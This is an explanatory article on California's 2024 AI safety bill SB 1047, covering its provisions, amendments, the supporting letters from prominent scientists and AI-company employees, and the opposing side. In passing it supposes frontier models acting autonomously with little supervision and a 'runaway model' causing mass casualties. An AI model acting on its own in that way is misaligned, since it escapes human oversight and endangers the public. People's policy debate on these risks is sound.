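# The AI Scientists' Letters in Support of California's SB 1047

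## The bill and the scientists who backed it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies building the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

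In the eight weeks before the veto, prominent researchers signed three public documents supporting the bill. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders on 7 August. A larger group of academics, including Lessig, published an open letter in early September. Current and former employees of AI companies, joined by Hinton, issued a statement on 9 September.

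### Which models and which harms

Nearly everything in the bill depended on two definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further), if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

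A startup that spent $2 million adapting a giant model to read X-rays would not have counted as a developer under the bill. A laboratory whose own model cost $80 million would not have counted either, however capable the model was. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system met the definition. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

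A "critical harm" was a disaster that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or "materially enabled". The definition took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
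- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

If a model wrote working instructions for taking down a regional power grid, and the resulting blackout cost $600 million, the harm would meet the definition. The theft of $5 million from bank accounts by a model would fall far short, and so would discrimination by a biased hiring tool. The definition also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

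### What a developer had to do

The duties started before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy under its own control. (Copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves lay outside this duty.)

The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its testing procedure, how the tests allowed for later modifications of the model, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and review the protocol every year. It also had to publish a version with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and give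 the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made this judgment itself, without needing an agency's approval in advance, but the Attorney General could sue afterwards.

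The bill also set duties that lasted as long as the model stayed in use. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first release and every year after that. From 1 January 2026, the bill required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer also had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Incidents included theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

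The bill also barred developers from stopping staff, contractors or unpaid advisers who wanted to take evidence of a violation or an unreasonable risk to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and from punishing them for doing so. This protection applied even if the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the company had broken no law. The bill also required developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

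If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $200 million of computing power to train, the maximum penalty would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

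### Strict liability, reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Much of the dispute over the bill was about how careful a developer had to be, and three legal standards came up repeatedly. An example shows how they differ. Suppose a developer uses the best methods available to test whether its model can help someone make pathogens, finds no sign that it can, and releases it. A year later, someone uses a trick that nobody had foreseen to get instructions for making a pathogen from the model, and many people die.

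SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, which would have made AI developers legally responsible for harm their models caused even if they had not been careless. The usual textbook case of strict liability is the keeper of a tiger, who must pay for the harm it does no matter how good the cage was. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, cited the absence of strict liability as one sign that the bill was modest.

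Under the reasonable care standard, a developer's liability depends on its conduct. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The developer in the example would probably escape liability, because a sensible competitor would have tested in the same way and missed the same trick. The final bill gave courts four factors to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

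Before the wording changed to reasonable care, the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required the protocol to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", but it still seems to require more than diligence. If the science of testing was too immature to justify confidence in any model, a careful developer might have failed the standard through no fault of its own. Brookings judged that reasonable assurance probably demanded more of developers, while reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it, so the change likely traded some rigour for legal certainty.

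### From introduction to veto

The bill changed a good deal in eight months, and the three documents do not all concern the same version of it.

- **7 February 2024.** Wiener introduced SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio were already on board: both supplied endorsements for the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.
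- **21 May.** The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*.
- **18 June to 3 July.** Two Assembly committees approved it, by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, with amendments. The text of 3 July then stood for six weeks.
- **7 August.** Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell sent the four-author letter.
- **15 August.** The bill advanced to the Assembly floor with major amendments, which Tech Policy Press links to engagement with industry. The revised text appeared on 19 August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists a further revision on 22 August.
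- **28 and 29 August.** The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9.
- **Early September.** The academics' letter appeared, in the week before the employees' statement.
- **9 September.** The bill reached Newsom's desk. On the same day around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published their statement, as reported in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).
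- **29 September.** Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, returned the bill unsigned, objecting mainly that it picked out models by their size and cost.

The four-author letter came eight days before the 15 August amendments and defended the stricter text of 3 July. The academics and the employees wrote after the final votes, about the less strict amended version.

### The 15 August amendments

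Calvin, who drew up the fullest list of the changes, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors. Set beside the text of 3 July, the amendments were these:

| Subject | Text of 3 July | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, with factors for judging it |
| Civil penalties | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
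| Compliance papers | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| Court orders | Express power to order shutdown or deletion of a harmful model | General power to grant injunctions |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine, with more safety and security experts |
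| Fine-tuning | Computing threshold only | Added $10 million threshold, counting only a developer's own spending |
| Tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Published with redactions, full copies to the Attorney General on request |
| Auditors | Non-binding guidance | Binding rules, with penalties for knowing misrepresentation |
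| Contractors | Own internal whistleblower channel | Use of the developer's channel |
| Whistleblower complaints | Officials free to publish | Officials free to publish, with redactions |
| Scope of harm | "Caused or enabled" by a model | "Caused or materially enabled" |
| Public information | Exempt if publicly accessible | Exempt only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |
| Prices | Uniform public price schedules | No such duty |
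| CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster | Department of Technology | University of California, where possible |

Most of these changes softened the bill, but some strengthened it. They required developers to publish their protocols, put auditors under binding rules, and narrowed the exemption for public information. Calvin gives the example of an expert assembling a bioweapon recipe from obscure virology papers, which the new wording brought within the bill. The final text also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028, the date in the July text, to 2026, a change Calvin does not list.

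### The four professors

Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said then that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were decades away.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, is another pioneer of the same technique. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That July he appeared before a US Senate subcommittee. The article in which Pillay and Booth (2024) broke the news of the four-author letter includes a picture of that hearing.

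Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who opposed SB 1047 and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Hinton also holds a Nobel Prize in Physics, but he was not yet a laureate when the letters were being weighed in August and September 2024. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced his prize on 8 October, nine days after the veto.

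Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. He had been writing about the risks since the mid-2010s. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that a sufficiently capable machine pursuing a fixed objective would do harm if people specified that objective badly. He too signed the March 2023 call for a pause.

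All three computer scientists had also signed the extinction statement of May 2023, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety. Its signers wanted the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as seriously as it treats nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and technology executives signed it. The Center's advocacy affiliate, the Action Fund, later sponsored SB 1047, so the bill's campaigners and its best-known scientific supporters had worked together before.

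Lawrence Lessig is a lawyer who teaches at Harvard Law School. He founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences, and wrote some of the first influential books on how law applies to the internet. Before 2024 he was known for that work and for his campaigns against money in politics, not for warnings about AI. In June 2024 he was representing, without pay, a group of current and former OpenAI employees who wanted the freedom to raise safety concerns in public, which gave him a direct interest in the bill's whistleblower provisions. His legal expertise was relevant to whether SB 1047 was sound law, while the letter's technical authority on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe came from the other three signatories.

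## What the letters said and who signed them

Hinton and Bengio had backed SB 1047 six months before they wrote to Newsom. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, his office published a comment from each. Hinton recalled that forty years earlier, when he was training the first version of the algorithms behind tools like ChatGPT, nobody, including himself, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He thought the bill took a "very sensible approach" to balancing the technology's promise against its risks, and he wanted "legislation with real teeth". He saw California as a natural place to start, since the technology had taken off there.

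Bengio said that AI systems above a certain level of capability could endanger democracies and public safety, so developers should test them and apply suitable safety measures. He described the bill as a practical way to achieve this and "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators", which suggests that he would have accepted a stricter law.

By August the emphasis had changed, and Hinton signed a letter calling the same bill "remarkably light-touch". The two descriptions are compatible if the bill has few requirements but enforces them. The change was probably due in part to the audience. In February the bill's supporters had to show that it would achieve something, whereas by August they were mostly answering people who thought it would do too much.

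### The four-author letter

The letter of 7 August went to Newsom, state Senate leader Mike McGuire and Assembly speaker Robert Rivas. Pillay and Booth noted that the Assembly was due to vote on the bill later that month.

Bengio and colleagues began by writing that they had worked throughout their careers to advance AI but were deeply worried about "severe risks" from the next generation of systems if companies developed it without enough care and oversight. They warned that people might misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons. Companies were also building autonomous agents, which take significant actions without human direction, and the signers expected these to add to the danger as AI outperformed people in more and more fields.

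In the letter, the signers offered their own judgment, "as some of the experts who understand these systems most", rather than a worked scenario, experimental result or probability.

#### The bill as a bare minimum

The four called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and listed what it left out as support. The bill set up no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission before training or releasing a model. It let companies assess the risks themselves and did not hold them strictly liable even if a catastrophe followed.

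All four points are comparisons between SB 1047 and a tougher law that a legislature might have written. Opponents compared it with the status quo, in which developers had no such duties, and by that measure even a short list of duties is a large change. So the two sides could agree on what every clause of the bill required and still disagree about whether it was modest.

The signers also warned that it would be "a historic mistake to strike out the basic measures of this bill", which the Assembly could still amend. They said the mistake would become more obvious "within a year", once companies had released more capable systems.

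#### The "science fiction" charge

Some AI investors had dismissed the bill as a response to science fiction. The signers conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary.

That is a weaker claim than saying a catastrophe is probable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testing and safeguards for one model cost $10 million, and the disaster they guard against would do $500 million of damage, the smallest amount the bill counted as a critical harm. The precautions pay for themselves if they lower the chance of the disaster by two percentage points. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points is enough. The signers therefore didn't need to show that a catastrophe was likely, but their argument about risk depended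 on the precautions being cheap, and so on their description of the bill as light-touch.

They also told sceptics that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should have no objection to being accountable for mitigating them, and that if the risks turned out to be real, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first argument is weaker than it looks. A company certain that its model cannot cause a disaster need not fear paying for one, but under the text of 3 July it would still have had to do the testing and paperwork, and it would have risked penalties for lapses that hurt nobody.

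On timing, the four saw "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades" if nobody took appropriate precautions.

#### Five replies on innovation

Opponents also said that the bill would damage innovation and push startups out of California. The signers called this false and gave five reasons:

- The bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, a sum beyond all but the largest startups.
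- Large developers had already promised to take many of the same safety measures voluntarily. (Leading companies had made such promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.)
- Similar regulations in Europe and China were more restrictive.
- The bill covered every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, so moving away would not help. The signers thought it "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid basic safety testing.
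- The public was losing confidence in AI, and safety checks would restore some of the confidence that companies needed to succeed.

Anyone could check the points about training cost and headquarters against the bill's text. The comparison with Europe and China was harder to check, because the signers did not name the foreign rules they meant. The point about public confidence was a forecast, and their only evidence for it was their observation that confidence was falling.

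Later in the letter, the signers argued that nobody could rely on voluntary promises when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". Bengio likewise told Pillay and Booth he worried that companies would not solve these risks on their own while they were racing for market share and profit. This is consistent with the signers' earlier use of the promises, because a law that repeats a company's promises adds little burden if the company keeps them and lets the state act if it does not. The benefit of those duties would therefore have come mainly from companies that would otherwise have broken their promises, and the signers did not estimate how common that would be.

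#### Aircraft, drugs and hairdressers

The signers argued that aircraft and medicines had become remarkably safe because industry and governments had worked deliberately to make them so, and that AI needed a comparable effort. They cited Boeing as an example of the opposite, writing that regulators had relaxed their rules and let the company regulate itself, with "horrific" results for the public and the industry. They were presumably referring to the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after the US aviation regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. They also complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops or hairdressers.

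These comparisons support a much stricter law than SB 1047. In the United States, a government agency must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers and a new drug before it goes on sale. A Californian hairdresser needs a state licence. SB 1047 required neither approval nor a licence, as the signers had pointed out in its favour, and its reliance on self-assessment is close to what they thought had gone wrong at Boeing. Someone persuaded by the Boeing example would probably want more than this bill, even with its audits and the Attorney General's power to sue. The signers avoided contradicting themselves by presenting the bill as a minimum and a "first step".

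#### Whistleblowers

The signers strongly endorsed the protections for employees who report safety concerns. They cited staff at some of the leading companies who had described "reckless" development, and wrote that the public could not blindly trust companies' assurances about putting safety first.

The rest of the bill depended on these protections more than the letter suggests. When a company assesses its own model, the people who worked on it are best placed to know if the assessment was careless or dishonest. An auditor who visits once a year and an Attorney General who asks for documents would see mostly what the company wrote down. Lessig had reason to know how hard it could be for staff to speak up, because of his work for his OpenAI clients.

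#### Why a state should act

The signers wrote that "in a perfect world" the rules would be federal. But Congress was gridlocked, and the Supreme Court had weakened federal agencies in June 2024 by ending "Chevron deference". Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. After the ruling, a federal agency that tried to extend an old statute to AI had to persuade judges that its reading was the best one. The ruling did not affect state legislatures' power to pass new laws.

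The signers thought California could lead on AI as it had on green energy and consumer privacy. They called President Biden's and Governor Newsom's executive orders on AI a good start, but said there were limits to what anyone could accomplish without new legislation. Pillay and Booth noted that Republicans were promising to reverse Biden's order if they won the November election. Lessig told Pillay and Booth by email that Newsom could make California "a national first-mover", and that no place was better suited to an early lead because so many top AI companies were based there.

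Wiener's office had made several of these arguments in February, six months before the letter. It had described Congress as paralysed and California's role as "indispensable", a word the professors also used. It had also cited the companies' voluntary commitments and argued that people adopt a technology only if they trust it. Much of the letter's political and economic case was therefore the campaign's standard case, though the overlap does not establish who drafted which sentence. The professors were best placed to add their own judgment of the risk.

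### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Put in order, with one step that the signers left mostly unspoken, the argument runs:

1. The next generation of AI models could help people attack infrastructure or develop weapons, autonomous agents will add to the danger, and some of this could happen within years. (Technical)
2. Safety testing and other precautions can reduce the danger. (Technical)
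3. Companies competing for profit will not take enough precautions unless a law obliges them to. (Economic)
4. SB 1047 obliges the largest developers to take basic precautions, without licences, prior approval or strict liability. (Legal)
5. Compliance will not drive developers out of California or do serious harm to innovation. (Economic)
6. Congress is unlikely to pass an equivalent law soon, and federal agencies cannot fill the gap. (Political, and partly legal)

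Conclusion: California should enact SB 1047.

The three computer scientists could speak with authority on the first premise, and Lessig on the legal ones. None of the four is an economist, and the letter contains no estimate of what compliance would cost or how companies would respond. They had little more expertise on gridlock in Congress than anyone who follows the news.

The letter's argument relied most heavily on its claim about the danger, because there was no case for the bill if the danger was negligible. The case would only have been weaker if Congress had been about to pass a good law. The claim about the danger was also the one the signers were best qualified to make, which is a point in the letter's favour.

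The letters offered little support for the idea that precautions work. They called testing necessary and cited aircraft and drugs as technologies that people had made safe. But engineers and doctors had decades of accidents and clinical trials to learn from, so these examples don't show that anyone in 2024 knew how to test whether an AI model could help with, say, a biological weapon.

The conclusion also assumes that the dangerous models are the expensive ones, which the letter never says. The signers mentioned the $100 million threshold only to reassure startups, and never argued that a cheaper model would be safe enough to exempt. Newsom's main objection in his veto message was to this assumption.

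### The academics' letter

Lessig kept arguing for the bill after the professors' letter. On 30 August, the day after the legislature's final vote, he published *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (Lessig, 2024) in The Nation, again calling the bill modest. According to the article's subheading, powerful technology interests were trying to kill the bill while claiming to support AI safety.

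In early September, he joined a larger group of academics in an open letter to the public. SB 1047 was aimed only at disasters, and according to Axios, the group admitted that the bill did not address every risk but called it a "solid step forward".

"Solid step forward" is also a more moderate phrase than "bare minimum". If the 3 July text had been the least that could work, the August amendments would have made the bill too weak. An academic who saw the bill as one step among several could support the amended version without deciding whether it still met that minimum.

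The size of the group is uncertain. The sponsors' press release on the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), lists "over 70 academic researchers", including Bengio and Hinton, among the bill's supporters. That figure covers the whole coalition, so it may include researchers who supported the bill without signing this letter.

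### The employees' statement

On 9 September, current and former staff of the leading AI companies published their statement. Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* describes it as one of several open letters to Newsom. The employees believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place.

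The word "feasible" addresses part of what the four professors had left out. Whether a company can test a model for dangerous abilities is a practical question, and people who build and test such models are better placed to answer it than most professors. The claim came without an example of a test that had worked, but some of the people making it were employed by companies that would have had to do the testing.

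The employees claimed less about risk than the professors had. Both of their examples could involve a person using AI to do harm, and the passages that Axios quoted do not mention agents acting on their own or systems overtaking human abilities. The employees also hedged with "may soon". A reader who found autonomous AI far-fetched could still have agreed with those passages.

#### Who signed it

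Hinton signed as a former employee of Google Brain, the company's AI research group. Axios also named Jan Leike and Rob Keele. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which researched how to control AI systems more capable than people, and had since moved to Anthropic. Keele was head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* adds Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and two former OpenAI employees who became whistleblowers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Saunders had led work at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

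Thirty-seven of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta, according to a San Francisco Standard breakdown quoted by Tech.co. Their signatures probably carry the most weight, because these signers publicly contradicted their employers on a business matter and had something to lose. Some people signed anonymously. OpenAI staff had particular reason to be cautious, because the company had made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. Tech.co reports that OpenAI backed away from this practice after a public outcry.

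Other signers faced less risk. Anthropic had by then concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so Olah and Leike were roughly in line with their company. Musk had backed the bill, which reduced the risk for Keele too. Signers who had left the industry had no job there to lose, though they might still have held shares or hoped to return.

The 37 names are good evidence that some insiders took the danger seriously enough to oppose their employers over it. But we can infer very little from them about what the average employee thought, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each employed far more people than signed.

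#### Why the counts differ

News reports and the sponsors gave different totals for the signatures on the employees' statement. Tech.co reported 113, while Axios wrote "around 120" on the day the statement was published. Lovely wrote "over 100" in an article on 11 September and "over 110" on 24 September in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* (2024). The sponsors claimed "120+" on the day of the veto.

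Most of these figures are compatible, since 113 is over 100 and over 110. The gap between 113 and 120 is harder to explain. Later signatures, if there were any, would not account for it, because Axios had the higher figure on the first day. Reporters may have counted the anonymous signers differently, or Axios may have rounded up. None of the reporters explained how they counted, so "at least 113" is the safest description.

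Nobody can get the size of the whole campaign by adding up the three documents, because Lessig and Hinton each signed two of them.

| | Four-author letter | Academics' letter | Employees' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 7 August 2024 | Early September 2024 | 9 September 2024 |
| Addressee | Newsom, McGuire and Rivas | The public | Newsom |
| Signers | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | A group of academics, including Lessig | At least 113 current and former staff of AI companies, including Hinton |
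| Claim about risk | Severe, with some catastrophic risks possible "within years" | Wider than the bill could address | The most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" |
| Claim about the bill | "Bare minimum" | "Solid step forward" | "Meaningful step forward" |

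## How the campaign used the signers' reputations and how opponents answered

The four professors' letter became public through an exclusive in TIME, which called them "renowned professors", explained what each was known for, and quoted emails from Bengio and Lessig. An exclusive gives a news outlet a reason to feature a document it might otherwise mention only briefly. The employees' statement came out a month later, also as an exclusive, in Axios.

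The sponsors also put the letter on their campaign website, with the signers' distinctions beside their names. Bengio's and Hinton's signature lines mention the Turing Award, Lessig's mentions Creative Commons, and Russell's gives his post as director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

Campaign groups then passed the letter on to their own readers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* called the signers "renowned AI experts" who supported the bill, and disclosed that the Center's Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors. The Future of Life Institute's *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk* went to more than 43,000 subscribers. It listed an article and a podcast by Bengio, an article by Lessig and the four-author letter among the bill's endorsements, so three entries on the list came from the same four people. It also described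 Hinton and Russell as Bengio's fellow "AI godfathers". TIME gives that nickname to Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun, and LeCun opposed the bill. Replacing LeCun with Russell made the field's founders look more united than they were.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, made the bluntest appeal to the scientists' authority. In August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had issued a statement against it. Gandhi replied to them in *Setting the Record Straight* that Bengio and Hinton were two of the most cited AI scientists, and that politicians should listen first to "the experts who laid the very foundation for the field".

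Someone who helped found a field understands its methods but may be no better than others at predicting where it will go. Hinton had admitted in February that he had not foreseen AI's progress. His remark is a reason to take the possibility of further surprises seriously and not to treat the founders' forecasts as settled knowledge.

By the end of the campaign, some of the signers were working openly with the sponsors. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action issued a press release that offered journalists interviews with Bengio, Lessig and Russell. Requests went to an address at the Center for AI Safety. The release also offered interviews with three former OpenAI employees and several actors, including Mark Ruffalo.

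### Who organised the letters

It is not known who drafted the four-author letter or who recruited its signers. TIME reported that the four "co-authored" it, but one of them, a sponsor or Wiener's office could have written the first draft. The origins of the academics' letter and the employees' statement are equally unclear.

Wiener's office facilitated the article that Bengio published in Fortune on 15 August, according to a note at the end of the article. Parts of it follow the letter closely, including a sentence on the "profound consequences" of today's choices for "current and future generations". Bengio may have reused his own words, or the campaign may have supplied material for both.

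Campaigns often draft statements for prominent supporters, and a professor who reads a draft, agrees with it and signs it is still giving his own opinion. But four signatures on one text show that four experts found the text acceptable, which is weaker evidence than if each had examined the bill and reached the same view alone.

Politicians and campaigners in Sacramento used the same method the following year. Wiener's 2025 release, published by the California State Senate, quoted the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett in support of a later AI bill. Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported on an open letter from AI scholars backing another bill, on voluntary testing. The organiser was clear in that case, because the nonprofit Fathom published the letter and co-sponsored the bill.

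### Bengio's answer to Li

The day before the four-author letter appeared, Fortune published an attack on SB 1047 by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the boom in neural networks. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not predict. She thought that a compulsory "kill switch" would frighten programmers away from open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that universities would suffer most because their students and researchers rely on these models.

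Li also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, and she considered its $100 million threshold arbitrary. Academic models were below it in 2024, but she wanted much more public investment in AI, which could push them above it. She said almost nothing about whether AI might cause a catastrophe. She called the bill "well-meaning" and offered to work with Wiener on a better one.

Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, began his reply to Li by expressing "enormous respect" for her science, then disputed her reading of the bill. It covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and its shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled, an exception written so that open-source developers could comply.

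He also made his own argument about open models. He wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it good in every circumstance, because nobody can take back a model after its release. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The example shows that release is irreversible, but it has little to do with SB 1047 because it is not the kind of disaster that the bill defined as a critical harm.

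Bengio also wrote that society could not let companies "grade their own homework", although the same article praised the bill for relying on self-assessment. The bill's independent audits partly reconcile the two statements. He did not answer Li's complaint about bias and deepfakes or her point about academic models growing past the threshold.

His reputation probably explains why Wiener's office wanted the article and why Fortune printed it, but the article relied on his reputation less than the letter had. He mentioned once that "many experts in the field, including myself" considered the bill a bare minimum, and most of the rest gave reasons that a reader could weigh without knowing who he was. He also hoped that "additional key amendments" would address some of the industry's concerns, a more conciliatory position than the letter's warning against striking out the bill's basic measures.

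### Lessig's case in The Nation

Two weeks later Lessig criticized the members of Congress who wanted a veto. He attributed the opposition to the power of money in American politics, the subject of his earlier campaigns. He said companies that claimed to have safety protocols already objected to a law requiring them because it would let auditors and whistleblowers check whether the companies followed them, and because the companies wanted safety to remain optional. He called the lobbying "extraordinary" but gave no figures for it.

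Lessig spent most of the article replying, as a lawyer, to particular claims by the members of Congress. They had written that the bill required firms to follow federal guidance that did not exist yet. Lessig pointed out that firms only had to consider such guidance. They had also complained that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and other present harms. He compared this to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods.

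Lessig spent longest on the kill switch requirement. He compared it to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers, which nobody thinks ruins the companies that use the grid. He then asked the members whether a developer that could stop a runaway model should leave it running after it had begun to cause mass casualties.

He could make these arguments with professional authority because they concerned the meaning of a statute and the ordinary law of negligence. For the danger itself, he relied on others, noting that OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all opposed the bill, believed or said they believed that their most powerful models might soon pose such risks. A company's admission that its own product could be dangerous is useful evidence because the company has a commercial reason to deny it, although a frightening product can also impress investors.

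### Other eminent scientists opposed the bill

A legislator cannot test an AI model herself, so it is reasonable for her to rely on people who can. How far she should rely on them depends on whether other experts agree, whether the question lies within their field, what might bias them and what evidence supports their opinion. Opponents of SB 1047 challenged the scientists on each of these points.

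Opponents of the bill also had scientists on their side. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed Li, LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the research group Google Brain, among the critics. Ng told her that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but that SB 1047 was not one of them. In her statement, Pelosi relied on Li much as the sponsors relied on Bengio and Hinton, describing her as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". By 26 August, Fortune (2024) was describing the dispute as one between the "Godmother of AI" and the "godfathers".

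Business groups used academic opposition in the same way. CalChamber (2024), the website of the California Chamber of Commerce, publicised Li's article and a statement by AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California (USC) and Stanford. The University of California signers included faculty, some of them at Russell's campus, Berkeley. The signers from USC and Stanford were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

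A rival appeal to Newsom, the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, had 228 signatures by mid-September, with at least four people listed twice. Most of the signers worked for startups, investment firms, technology companies or advocacy groups, but nine listed themselves as professors, including LeCun, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, and Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley. John Bradley, a signer from the investment firm Presidio Technology Partners, wrote that there was "enough disagreement" that the state should respect the "brilliant AI thinkers" who opposed the bill and pause. Opponents wanted Newsom to reach the same conclusion.

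These names show that scientists were not united behind SB 1047, but it is less clear whether they justify a pause. Suppose a legislator finds two experts equally credible. One puts the chance that a model will cause a $500 million disaster at 4%, and the other puts it at zero. The average is 2%, which would justify spending up to $10 million on precautions that prevented the disaster, even though one expert sees no danger. She would be right to hold back only if the precautions cost more, and Li's argument was largely about their cost.

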